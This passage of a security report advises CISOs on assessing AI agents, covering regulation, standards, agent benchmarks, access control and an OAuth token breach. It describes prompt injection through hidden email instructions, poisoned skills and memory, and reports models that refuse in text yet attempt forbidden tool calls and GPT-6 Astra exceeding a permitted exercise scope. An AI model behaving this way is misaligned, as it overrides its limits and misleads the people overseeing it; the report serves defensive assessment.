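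These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 26 wouldn't cover the invoice agent, and probably not the household insurer's agent either, because the list mentions only life and health insurance. An agent that ranks job applicants would very likely fall under it. The employer would then need to keep good records and have competent people oversee the agent, but Article 26 doesn't require it to red-team the agent. The Act gives the provider the main duties for testing, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that builds its own recruitment agent around a rented model may count as its provider and take on those duties as well.

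### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

British financial firms are already responsible for their agents under existing rules. On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its contact with industry, supervisory work and AI Lab. The examples are 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), and they cover tools that firms build, buy, receive inside other software or give to staff to support decisions.

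CISOs would recognise several of the failings. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI before deciding how to govern it, so there was no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Others relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign its product when the maker of the underlying model retired it, while another had avoided depending on a single provider. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

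The FCA also asks firms to test whether customers end up with good outcomes, which security checks usually leave out. In one of its examples, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. The household insurer could have run a few hundred old customer messages through its agent and asked policy staff to check every change. If the sample had included customers whose relatives were looking after their homes, the staff would probably have caught the mistake about unoccupied houses.

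The examples create no new requirements. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that AI is subject to existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work for good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. An insurer can disregard an example if it has a better method, but it still has to meet the duty behind that example.

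Lawyers expect the regulator to use this material in supervision. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) treats it as a sign of where scrutiny is likely, especially as firms move to more autonomous systems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that expectations will rise with a system's autonomy and the business's dependence on it. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported lawyers' warnings of supervision and enforcement over failings at more than 200 companies. Law firms have a financial interest in such forecasts, but the forecasts fit what the regulator did next.

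In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations specifically for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates, and which controls those risks require, both in normal operation and under stress. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

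The regulator also wants firms to prepare for their customers' agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. The bank can't answer these questions by checking its own agents, because it doesn't control the model or the instructions of a customer's agent.

### NIST's work and the voluntary standards

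The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the security standards that American companies follow, but its work on agents is at an early stage, and companies will probably have to wait for a finished standard. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. When the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance in May, they listed only two NIST documents as further reading: its general AI framework and its guide to zero trust, an approach to security that verifies every request.

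The general framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), groups a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. The measuring part calls for tests of security and reliability, but the company chooses the methods and decides what result is good enough. NIST does not certify companies that follow the framework.

Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The company is also expected to define how it will verify its AI systems. An outside auditor checks that these processes exist and work, but doesn't test whether the invoice agent can be tricked. The manufacturer could hold the certificate while the agent still had access to bank details, as long as the company had properly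 assessed and accepted the risk.

AIUC-1, by contrast, requires tests of an agent's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. To gain and keep a certificate, a company must have outside testers check at least quarterly how its agent responds to attacks and whether it makes unsafe tool calls. The standard also includes management requirements, such as plans for handling failures. The start-up has an interest in selling insurance, though it would also lose money if certified agents failed often.

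AIUC-1 mainly suits companies that sell agents. If the manufacturer bought its invoice agent from a certified vendor, the tests would cover the product as the vendor had set it up, but not the manufacturer's supplier database, where the excessive permission is.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* names ten types of risk, including attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and false information planted in an agent's memory. It is a good source of test scenarios, but it doesn't require any tests or management processes and has no pass or fail criteria.

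The toolkit Damore describes, written by more than 30 CISOs, covers governance, security controls, monitoring and operational risks. It is peer practice and mostly concerns how to manage agents. The CISOs' advice carries some weight because they do the job themselves. But CISOs who volunteer for weekly meetings on agents are probably better prepared than most, and their agreement doesn't show that their methods prevent incidents.

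### Do agent-specific standards work better?

Critics say general frameworks leave out the controls agents most need. A company can follow the NIST framework without asking whether an email could cause an agent to change a supplier record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly support this criticism, noting that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents and that the relevant standards are immature. But they recommend handling agents within existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because access control, monitoring and incident response still provide much of the protection needed.

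Nobody seems to have published controlled evidence that agent-specific standards reduce incidents. Such evidence would be hard to get because researchers would have to compare similar agents at companies with and without a standard, and count incidents the same way at both. Even then, careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have had fewer incidents anyway. Insurers' claims records could help in time. So could the FCA's plan to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, if firms report them consistently.

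This lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt certificates than to doubt testing. If a test shows that the invoice agent will change bank details simply because a supplier asks, the company has found a fault it can fix, regardless of any statistics about certified companies. A CISO with limited time would do better to test that one permission than to start a certification project, unless customers are asking for the certificate.

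### What to assess, and what would count as evidence

Few of these documents specify what evidence would be good enough, so the last column below goes further than they do in places. An assessor could reasonably ask for different evidence.

| What to assess | Who asks for it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent's account can do | Australian Signals Directorate; Australian Government | A list of permissions taken from each system, compared with what the task needs |
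| Which agents, tools and outside components are in use | Australian Signals Directorate | A register that matches the accounts and software versions actually running |
| How the agent behaves under attack and in ordinary work | Australian Signals Directorate; AIUC-1 | Repeated runs with the company's own permissions and realistic data, with the number of failures |
| Whether human oversight works | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems; FCA | The share of deliberately planted errors that the people checking the agent's work catch |
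| Whether customers get good outcomes | FCA | Results for different groups of customers, checked by staff who know the product |
| Whether the company can trace an action | Australian Signals Directorate; EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | One past action that someone reconstructs from the logs alone |
| Whether the company can stop the agent | Australian Government | A timed drill in which staff suspend the agent during a run |
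| Whether the supplier's claims hold and what happens if the model changes or disappears | FCA | The company's own repeat of some vendor tests, and a trial of the fallback |
| Who owns the risk | Australian Signals Directorate; ISO/IEC 42001; NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A signed record that names the risk owner and describes the residual risk |

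## Testing a model, testing an agent and testing a deployment

If a vendor tells the manufacturer that its invoice agent has passed safety testing, the manufacturer should ask what the vendor tested, because the same agent can pass one kind of test and fail another. The vendor may have tested the model alone, the model with tools in a generic test environment, or the agent with one customer's permissions and data.

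### Three kinds of test

A model-level test examines what the model writes in response to prompts. A tester could show the invoice agent's model 200 emails that ask for a change of bank details, and ask what it would do with each. The result is the share of emails for which the model says it would pass the request to a clerk. The model has no tools in this test, so it can't change anything.

An agent-level test adds instructions and tools, usually in an environment the tester built for many models. The tester could connect the model to a mock mailbox and a mock supplier database, send in the same 200 emails, and count the tool calls that would change an account number.

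A deployment-level test uses the permissions, data, connections and safeguards that the agent has or will have in the company. The manufacturer could copy its supplier database with the same permission settings, run the agent on the 200 emails, and compare every record before and after. It could also log in to the copy with the agent's account, without using the model, and try to overwrite a supplier's account number. That attempt would take a few minutes and would succeed.

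| Kind of test | What stays fixed | What the tester varies | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The model and its settings | Prompts | Text output |
| Agent-level | The model, with generic tools and instructions | Tasks and attacks | Tool calls, and sometimes their effects in the test environment |
| Deployment-level | The company's permissions, connections and safeguards | Business cases, attacks, and tool calls sent without the model | Changes in a copy of the company's systems |

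### From a safe model to a secure deployment

It is tempting to argue that the model passed its safety tests, so the deployment is secure. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model refused harmful requests in the tests.
2. A model that refuses in text also avoids the matching tool calls.
3. An agent built on that model behaves in the company much as it did in the tests.
4. Harm can reach the company's systems only if the model misbehaves.

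The test results may well be accurate for text, but they may not carry over to tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) examined this directly in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance and employment, and asked for data that each field's rules protected. Some requests used jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Software recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final message refused the request.

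Sometimes the model refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call. This happened in 219 interactions, or about 5%, even when its instructions included a safety reminder. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases, or 79%. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

These figures need careful reading because Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal on the last message, after the tool calls had finished. A model may sometimes have fetched the data, seen what it was and then declined to pass it on. That is still an unauthorised read, but it is less alarming than refusing and acting at the same moment. However, if the forbidden call had changed a bank account number, a later refusal would have come too late to prevent it.

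The experiment also shows that an agent can score well by doing very little. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, far more than the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of interactions. An invoice agent that never opened the supplier database would appear safe in such a test, but clerks would soon stop using it.

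The assumption that an agent will behave the same way in the company is also weak, because each company writes its own instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of interactions with the safety reminder and in 16% with the encouragement to use tools. An accounts department might innocently tell its agent to check every available record before answering, which is close to encouraging it to use tools.

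### AgentCanary: the same model in different surroundings

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's surroundings matter. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, published in June by researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and three Chinese universities. Each of its 496 tasks runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with working tools and prepared material such as an inbox, web pages or a virtual bank account. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays, but the email hides an instruction to read bank credentials from a file and send recent transactions to an outside address. Because the tools work, an agent that obeys exports the transactions within the container, and the software records the files it touched and the connections it opened. The outside services are imitations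 and belong to no particular company, so this is a fairly realistic agent-level test.

Of the 496 tasks, 181 hide instructions in outside content. Another 110 give the agent a malicious add-on, known as a poisoned skill, and 104 start with false or harmful entries in the agent's memory. Fifty-five tasks have no attacker, and in the remaining 46 the user asks for something harmful.

Li and colleagues score each run on whether the agent avoided harm, recognised the risk and finished the legitimate work. Where all three apply, avoiding harm counts for 60% of the total and the others for 20% each. Keeping the scores separate was useful because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for avoiding harm from instructions hidden in otherwise ordinary content, but below 25 for recognising them. An agent may avoid harm in such cases simply because it sticks closely to its task, so a slightly different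 attack might work.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 12 models tested, at 83.9, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus at 69.7 and GPT-5.4 at 68.5. GLM-4.7-Flash came last at 37.9. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 12.9% of runs for the best model and 61.7% for the worst. The type of attack mattered at least as much. Averaged across the models, unsafe outcomes occurred in 9% of tasks with hidden instructions, 42% of those with contaminated memory and 62% of those with poisoned skills whose harmful code was hidden in a script. The invoice agent uses no outside skills, so the manufacturer could ignore the last figure. But the agent keeps notes on suppliers, so the manufacturer's CISO should find out whether a supplier's email can influence them.

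Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every run. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge after a small pilot in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's. They repeated the benchmark four times with two of the models and found little variation, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences, but the repeats did not test whether the judge favours itself. The winner's lead is therefore less certain than the gaps among the other models. The ranking also predates GPT-6 Astra.

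The comparison between agent frameworks doesn't have this weakness, because it used eight models from other developers. A framework is the software that runs the agent's loop and passes on its tool calls. With the same tasks and judge, the three frameworks had almost the same average score, between 50.4 and 52.3. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on the OpenClaw framework and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 on OpenClaw and 71.7 on Hermes. DeepSeek did worse on Hermes partly because stricter tool permissions made its calls fail earlier and left more tasks unfinished. A vendor's result for a model is therefore hard to apply to a company that runs the model in a different framework.

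Adding defences changed the results less. Li and colleagues tried three open-source security tools on five models, and the change in overall score ranged from a 3.6-point loss to an 8-point gain. One tool, Shield, cut GLM-5's rate of unsafe outcomes caused by hidden instructions from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate tasks the model completed fell from 96.1% to 85.1%.

Controls outside the model still matter, although tools that try to spot suspicious actions can miss an attack or block honest work. A permission that prevents the agent's account from changing bank details works without detecting an attack.

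### Harm that doesn't depend on the model

A deployment could be insecure even if its model never misbehaved. In an October 2026 advisory, SC Media argued that passing adversarial tests doesn't prove enforcement, because the model may refuse a request that the system around it would have carried out.

Its main example is a retrieval system, which searches a company's documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. Each user should get answers only from documents they have permission to open. A typical test sends hostile prompts through the user's chat window and checks that the model declines. But the model may decline even though the retrieval system has already added a confidential document to the model's input. To find that fault, a tester has to request documents the user isn't allowed to open and check that the system blocks them before they reach the model.

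The invoice agent has a similar weakness because its account can read every purchase order. If a supplier's email cited a competitor's order number, no technical limit would stop the agent from looking up the competitor's prices. The agent can't send email, so the prices would probably stay inside the company, but they might end up in the notes on that supplier or, if the clerk didn't notice, in the reference line of a payment.

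SC Media uses the term "control surfaces" for the places where limits must hold. A companion SC Media article, *What AI validation actually tests*, counts six of them but describes only five. The tests in the last column apply the control surfaces to the invoice agent.

| Control surface | What must hold | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context integrity | The agent keeps to its purpose whichever source contains hostile instructions | Put the same request to change bank details in an email, an attachment, a purchase order and the agent's notes |
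| Retrieval scope | The system returns only records within the permitted scope | Request an unrelated purchase order with the agent's account |
| Tool and agent scope | A series of permitted steps can't add up to a forbidden result | Change a supplier's telephone number and bank details, then draft a payment to the new account |
| Output handling | Risky outputs reach a person before they take effect | Draft an unusually large payment and check that it can't skip the clerk |
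| Policy constraints | Something enforces each written rule | Try to change bank details, which the written instructions forbid |

Of these surfaces, retrieval is easier to check than prompt and context integrity. The company can determine definitively whether its database returned the record, but prompt and context integrity still depends largely on the model, because hostile text reaches it together with the company's instructions. SC Media warns that retrieval tests assume the underlying access rights are correct. If a clerk has been given access to payroll by mistake, a retrieval system that works correctly will still show the clerk everyone's salary.

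The advisory gives no figures on how many companies test the wrong way or what this has cost them, but a company can check the argument on its own systems with one forbidden request.

Ordinary software flaws can also turn a limited attack on the model into a serious one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. But when the experts combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, they got past those protections in about half of their attempts. An attacker could then have controlled the computer systems available in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. Testing only the model's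 text would have missed the flaws, and conventional software testers might have found them but dismissed them as harmless.

### When the model refuses and when the control blocks

The model may refuse a harmful request. If it complies, a control boundary may still block the tool call.

| | Control boundary blocks the action | Control boundary permits the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | Nothing changes, and a second protection stands behind the model | Nothing changes, but only the model's behaviour prevented harm |
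| **Model complies** | Nothing changes, and the system can log the blocked attempt | The harmful change goes through |

Three of the four combinations leave the company's records untouched, so a tester who only looks for damage can't tell them apart. When the model refuses, it makes no tool call, and the test doesn't show whether the boundary would have blocked one. Suppose the invoice agent refuses 200 requests to release a payment and 200 requests to change bank details. The results look identical, even though the payment system would have blocked every release and the supplier database would have accepted every change.

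SC Media recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker and checking whether the system still blocks the action. The manufacturer can do this easily by sending the tool call directly to a copy of each system with the agent's credentials, because it doesn't first need to find an email that tricks the model.

Blocking an agent's forbidden calls doesn't necessarily make the model attempt fewer of them. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs without any controls with runs in which software blocked such calls. The models attempted them about equally often in both, differing by at most 4.5 percentage points, although the experiment could have missed a real effect smaller than about 10 points. Under neutral instructions, blocking reduced leaks of personal data by between 6 and 31 points, depending on the model. Because models may keep attempting forbidden calls when software blocks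 them, there is good reason to log the blocked calls and read the logs.

In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls and tried to read four production credentials, but the software blocked the calls. Without those controls, the calls would have exposed the credentials, and a company that relied on the model's caution would have had no protection.

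Boundaries are also limited to what they can check. A database can verify that an agent is allowed to change telephone numbers, but not that the new number belongs to the supplier. Checking calls one at a time can miss harmful combinations. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier research in which attackers achieved their goal more than 90% of the time by chaining calls that were individually harmless.

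### Does a weak model make a deployment insecure?

For much the same reason, a company that uses a weak model doesn't necessarily have an insecure deployment. Imagine two firms whose agents use the same model and can release payments without a person's approval. The first firm's agent can pay any account. The second firm's payment system accepts only accounts on a list of approved suppliers, and the agent can't edit the list.

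Each firm receives 1,000 fraudulent emails asking for payment to a new account, and the model mistakes 2% of them for genuine requests. Each agent therefore attempts 20 fraudulent payments. All 20 go out at the first firm, while the second firm's payment system rejects all of them. If both firms switched to a weaker model that missed 10% of the fraudulent emails, the first would send 100 fraudulent payments and the second would still send none. With a better model that missed only 0.5%, the first firm would send five, which is still more than the second firm would send with the weaker model.

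The second firm's agent could still pay an approved supplier twice or pay the wrong amount. The list also protects the firm only if nobody can add an account without approval. If the agent could edit the list, as the manufacturer's agent can edit bank details, the fraud would take two tool calls instead of one. A tester should therefore try both to change the list and to pay an account that isn't on it.

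Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, arguing for such limits. She says agents with narrow permissions "simply cannot access what they were never granted". The article also reports research from a Stanford laboratory in which attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. These results are weak evidence about the invoice agent because the attacks used fine-tuning, which means training the model further, and a fraudster who can only send emails cannot do that.

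A weak model can make for a poor deployment, particularly when the job requires the action that could do harm. The household insurer's agent has to change policies, so customers depend on the model's judgement unless a person confirms each change. A weak model also leaves more for imperfect controls to catch. If a control let through one fraudulent payment in 100, a firm where 100 attempts reached the control would expect to lose one payment, while a firm where 20 did would probably lose none.

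### What model-level tests do well

Model-level tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Even with mock tools, Cartagena and Teixeira completed about 17,500 runs in two days for about $120 in fees. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari of Infosys, an IT services company, find that automated adversarial testing is faster and more consistent than manual testing, which takes skilled people a lot of time.

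This makes model-level tests useful for choosing a supplier. The manufacturer could send the same 200 emails to three models in an afternoon, before it builds anything, and drop a model that readily agrees to change bank details. It should use emails like those it normally receives and run them several times. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal, varies between sessions and means little when testers compare different applications or use prompts from an unrelated field.

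Developers and government institutes can also look for weaknesses that no single customer could find. For example, OpenAI worked with government experts to test its safeguards against biological misuse. A developer's tests can also stop a model from reaching customers. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI dropped the release because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done.

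### What a CISO can take from a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and known weaknesses, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. It is probably the most detailed safety evidence a customer gets without asking, though the developer chooses what to include. It applies to a named version of the model, so the CISO should first check that the vendor's agent uses that version.

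The failures reported in a card are often its most useful parts. If a card shows that the model sometimes followed hidden instructions in attachments, the manufacturer should include such attachments in its own test. The CISO should also check whether each result comes from a test with text alone or from an agent with tools, how many attempts the testers made, and whether the developer's safeguards were active. A customer that rents the model through another vendor may not have the same safeguards, and only the vendor can confirm which ones are in place.

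Results from outside testers need the same scrutiny. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software outside the permitted scope of a security exercise. AISI ran the exercise in a simulation, with the model's filters for blocking such activity (cyber classifiers) switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model may also have behaved differently if it detected the simulation.

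The result is a good reason not to rely solely on the model to follow instructions, and Cyber Security 360's *GPT-6 Astra e l'attacco alla supply chain* draws the same conclusion and calls for independent controls. The manufacturer can't infer from this result how often an invoice agent with the usual safeguards would exceed its instructions.

In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and a newer version took over a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some of the test conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a router mistake gave them an easier start than the testers intended. AISI also noted that a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results, so other conditions may have made them look less dangerous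 than they are.

Like a vendor's certificate, a system card can't cover the customer's own permissions, so the manufacturer would still have to test those itself.

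## What an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do

Before the manufacturer can test the invoice agent's permissions, it must decide what the agent should be allowed to do. "Allowed" could refer to the agent's written instructions, which forbid it to change bank details, or to its access to the supplier database, which lets it change them.

### Four kinds of authority

Technical access is what the company's systems let the agent's account do. Formal permission is what the company's rules allow the agent to do, as set out in the agent's instructions, a policy or an approved access request. The approved purpose is the job someone agreed to run the agent for. The authority of the person giving the instruction also matters, because an agent usually acts for someone, and that person may not be entitled to what they ask for.

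What an agent is able to do can differ from what it is allowed to do in several ways. Suppose each of the manufacturer's clerks may see purchase orders only for the departments they serve, while the rule for the agent allows it to read purchase orders, with no restriction by department.

| Request to the invoice agent | Technical access | Formal permission | Approved purpose | Requester's authority |
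|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier emails its new telephone number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster posing as the supplier emails a new number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clerk asks what the research department has bought, though her own account can't show its orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The clerk who handles bank details asks the agent to enter an account number he has verified | Yes | No | No | Yes |
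| The finance manager asks the agent to release a payment | No | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary access review, which compares accounts with the rules, would find only the problem with bank details. It would miss the clerk's question about the research department, because the agent's account matches the rule. Only someone who knows that paying invoices doesn't involve answering such questions would object.

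That person often isn't the CISO. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott says that he can assess risk and put controls in place, but that the data's owners tend to know whether a dataset suits a particular task. He suggests asking vendors to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data it doesn't need. Some products block the request, and others only report it afterwards. This is a good question, though it favours Immuta's own products, which control access to data.

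Many companies seem not to write down what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option.

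### The confused deputy

If the agent answers the clerk's question about the research department, she has used it as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with few rights gets to do what they couldn't do themselves. The purchase-order system returns the records because the request comes from the agent's account, which is allowed to read every order, so she doesn't need a stolen password.

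The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges through it, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs attribute the activity to a trusted agent. A review that rated each component separately would probably have passed the minor tool as low-risk.

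In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs, which may have been the best record of the insider's activity on the network. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks for it.

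Several fairly cheap controls could have saved the logs. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs, requiring a person to approve any request to delete them, and checking that the caller belongs to an authorized group of users. Denying write access is the most reliable, since it doesn't depend on who asks or how the model interprets the request.

A more general remedy is to limit the agent to what the person asking could do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organization), and three colleagues. They argue that an agent shouldn't be able to retrieve a record for someone who can't retrieve it through the normal application. The company's existing access system should apply that person's permissions when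 the agent runs its query, so the record never reaches the model.

Some security leaders want agents to have less access than their users. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). Scott also treats agents as lower-trust identities, because they may finish a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting access. Both views are consistent with a rule that an agent may do only what its approved task and the requester's rights both allow. Under this rule, the finance manager can't release payments through the invoice agent, and the clerk can't use it to read the research department's orders.

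This rule works badly for the invoice agent's main job. Most of its runs start with an email from a supplier, and suppliers have no rights in the manufacturer's systems, so applying the rule literally would stop the agent from doing anything in those runs. The manufacturer has to decide which actions an outside email can trigger on its own. Those limits also reduce the damage that instructions hidden in an email could do. Drafting a payment seems acceptable because two people check the draft. Changing a supplier's telephone number should probably wait until a clerk has called the old number.

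### How access outgrows the task

Even well-chosen permissions tend to grow. *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an ITPro article written by a vendor, describes how this usually happens. To prove that a pilot agent works, a team gives it an existing account or key. The agent goes into production with the same access and gets broader permissions as it takes on new tasks. An agent may also inherit the permissions of the employee who created it and keep them after that employee changes jobs.

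Employees accumulate access in much the same way, but Scott thinks the problem is different for agents. One agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create another agent to do part of the job, which requires decisions about access that nobody considered at deployment. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, so nobody has to remember to remove them.

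A system is also vulnerable if it checks permissions only at start-up. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker reaches functions for managing customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again on every tool call would make this attack much harder. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the most critical design pattern for securing agents is default-deny, in which software blocks any tool call that nobody has specifically permitted.

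Shared credentials cause trouble mostly after something has gone wrong. Suppose the manufacturer adds an agent that answers suppliers' questions and gives it the invoice agent's key to the supplier database. If a bank account number changes overnight, investigators can tell from the database log which key was used, but not which agent used it. Cancelling the key stops both agents. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that when nobody clearly owns an agent, investigators may not know whether it is misbehaving or doing what someone configured it to do.

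A compromised agent can also misdirect other agents that trust it. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* cites a Cisco example in which a compromised research agent hides instructions in its output and a financial agent then makes unintended trades. This could happen even if the financial agent had only the access it was supposed to have.

Scott recommends that an agent handing over part of a task pass on only the access that part requires, and only until that part is finished. He also wants security teams to be able to trace any action back to the original request. If a log lists only a service account, they can't tell from it who authorised the action or why. The agencies would let agents delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

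### The Vercel breach

An attacker with stolen access can do harm without manipulating a model. An AI tool that works inside other applications often holds an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Anyone who copies the token can generally use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

In June 2025 Context AI released an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a customer, but according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

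An intruder entered Context AI's AWS environment in March 2026. The company says it stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one affected customer and shut the product down. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's email and document system, Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings an application reads when it runs. Customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, but the variables could still contain passwords and keys to other systems, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace those credentials.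 Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

Each company emphasises the other's part in the incident. Context AI notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Vercel says that the incident began at Context AI and calls the attacker highly sophisticated. Both accounts can be true, and stricter settings at Vercel could have stopped the attack even after the theft at Context AI.

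Neither company reports that a model misbehaved, so testing the office suite's model would probably not have revealed anything useful. The employee had signed up for a tool that makes documents and presentations, but the token gave access to much more than that work required. The tool would not have appeared on a list of the AI products Vercel had bought.

Much the same thing had happened in 2025 to customers of Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft. Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that intruders accessed its GitHub account, entered Drift's AWS environment, and took customers' OAuth tokens, which they used to reach the customers' data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's investigators, initially reported thefts through Drift's connection to Salesforce, a customer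 database. Two days later, the investigators advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

### Assessing an agent's access step by step

A company can start looking for its agents in its register, but agents also leave traces in the accounts and keys that systems have issued, in the lists of outside applications connected to work accounts, and in expense claims for AI subscriptions. Vercel could have found the office suite in its list of connected applications. The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the register. This would quickly bring forward the owners of forgotten agents, though a company should warn people first.

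Practitioners disagree about how complete the inventory of agents must be before other work starts. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that security tools should discover every agent in an environment at any time. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that companies can begin without a full inventory, by restricting the agent that can reach the data they can least afford to lose. His approach makes sense for a small team, but the Vercel breach is a good reason to keep searching for agents, because few people would have made an employee's presentation tool their first priority.

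Each agent needs a named owner in the business who can say what it is for. Nandakumara would keep an agent out of production if the company can't name its owner. ITPro's article also suggests giving each agent an expiry date, so the owner has to request access again if the agent still needs it.

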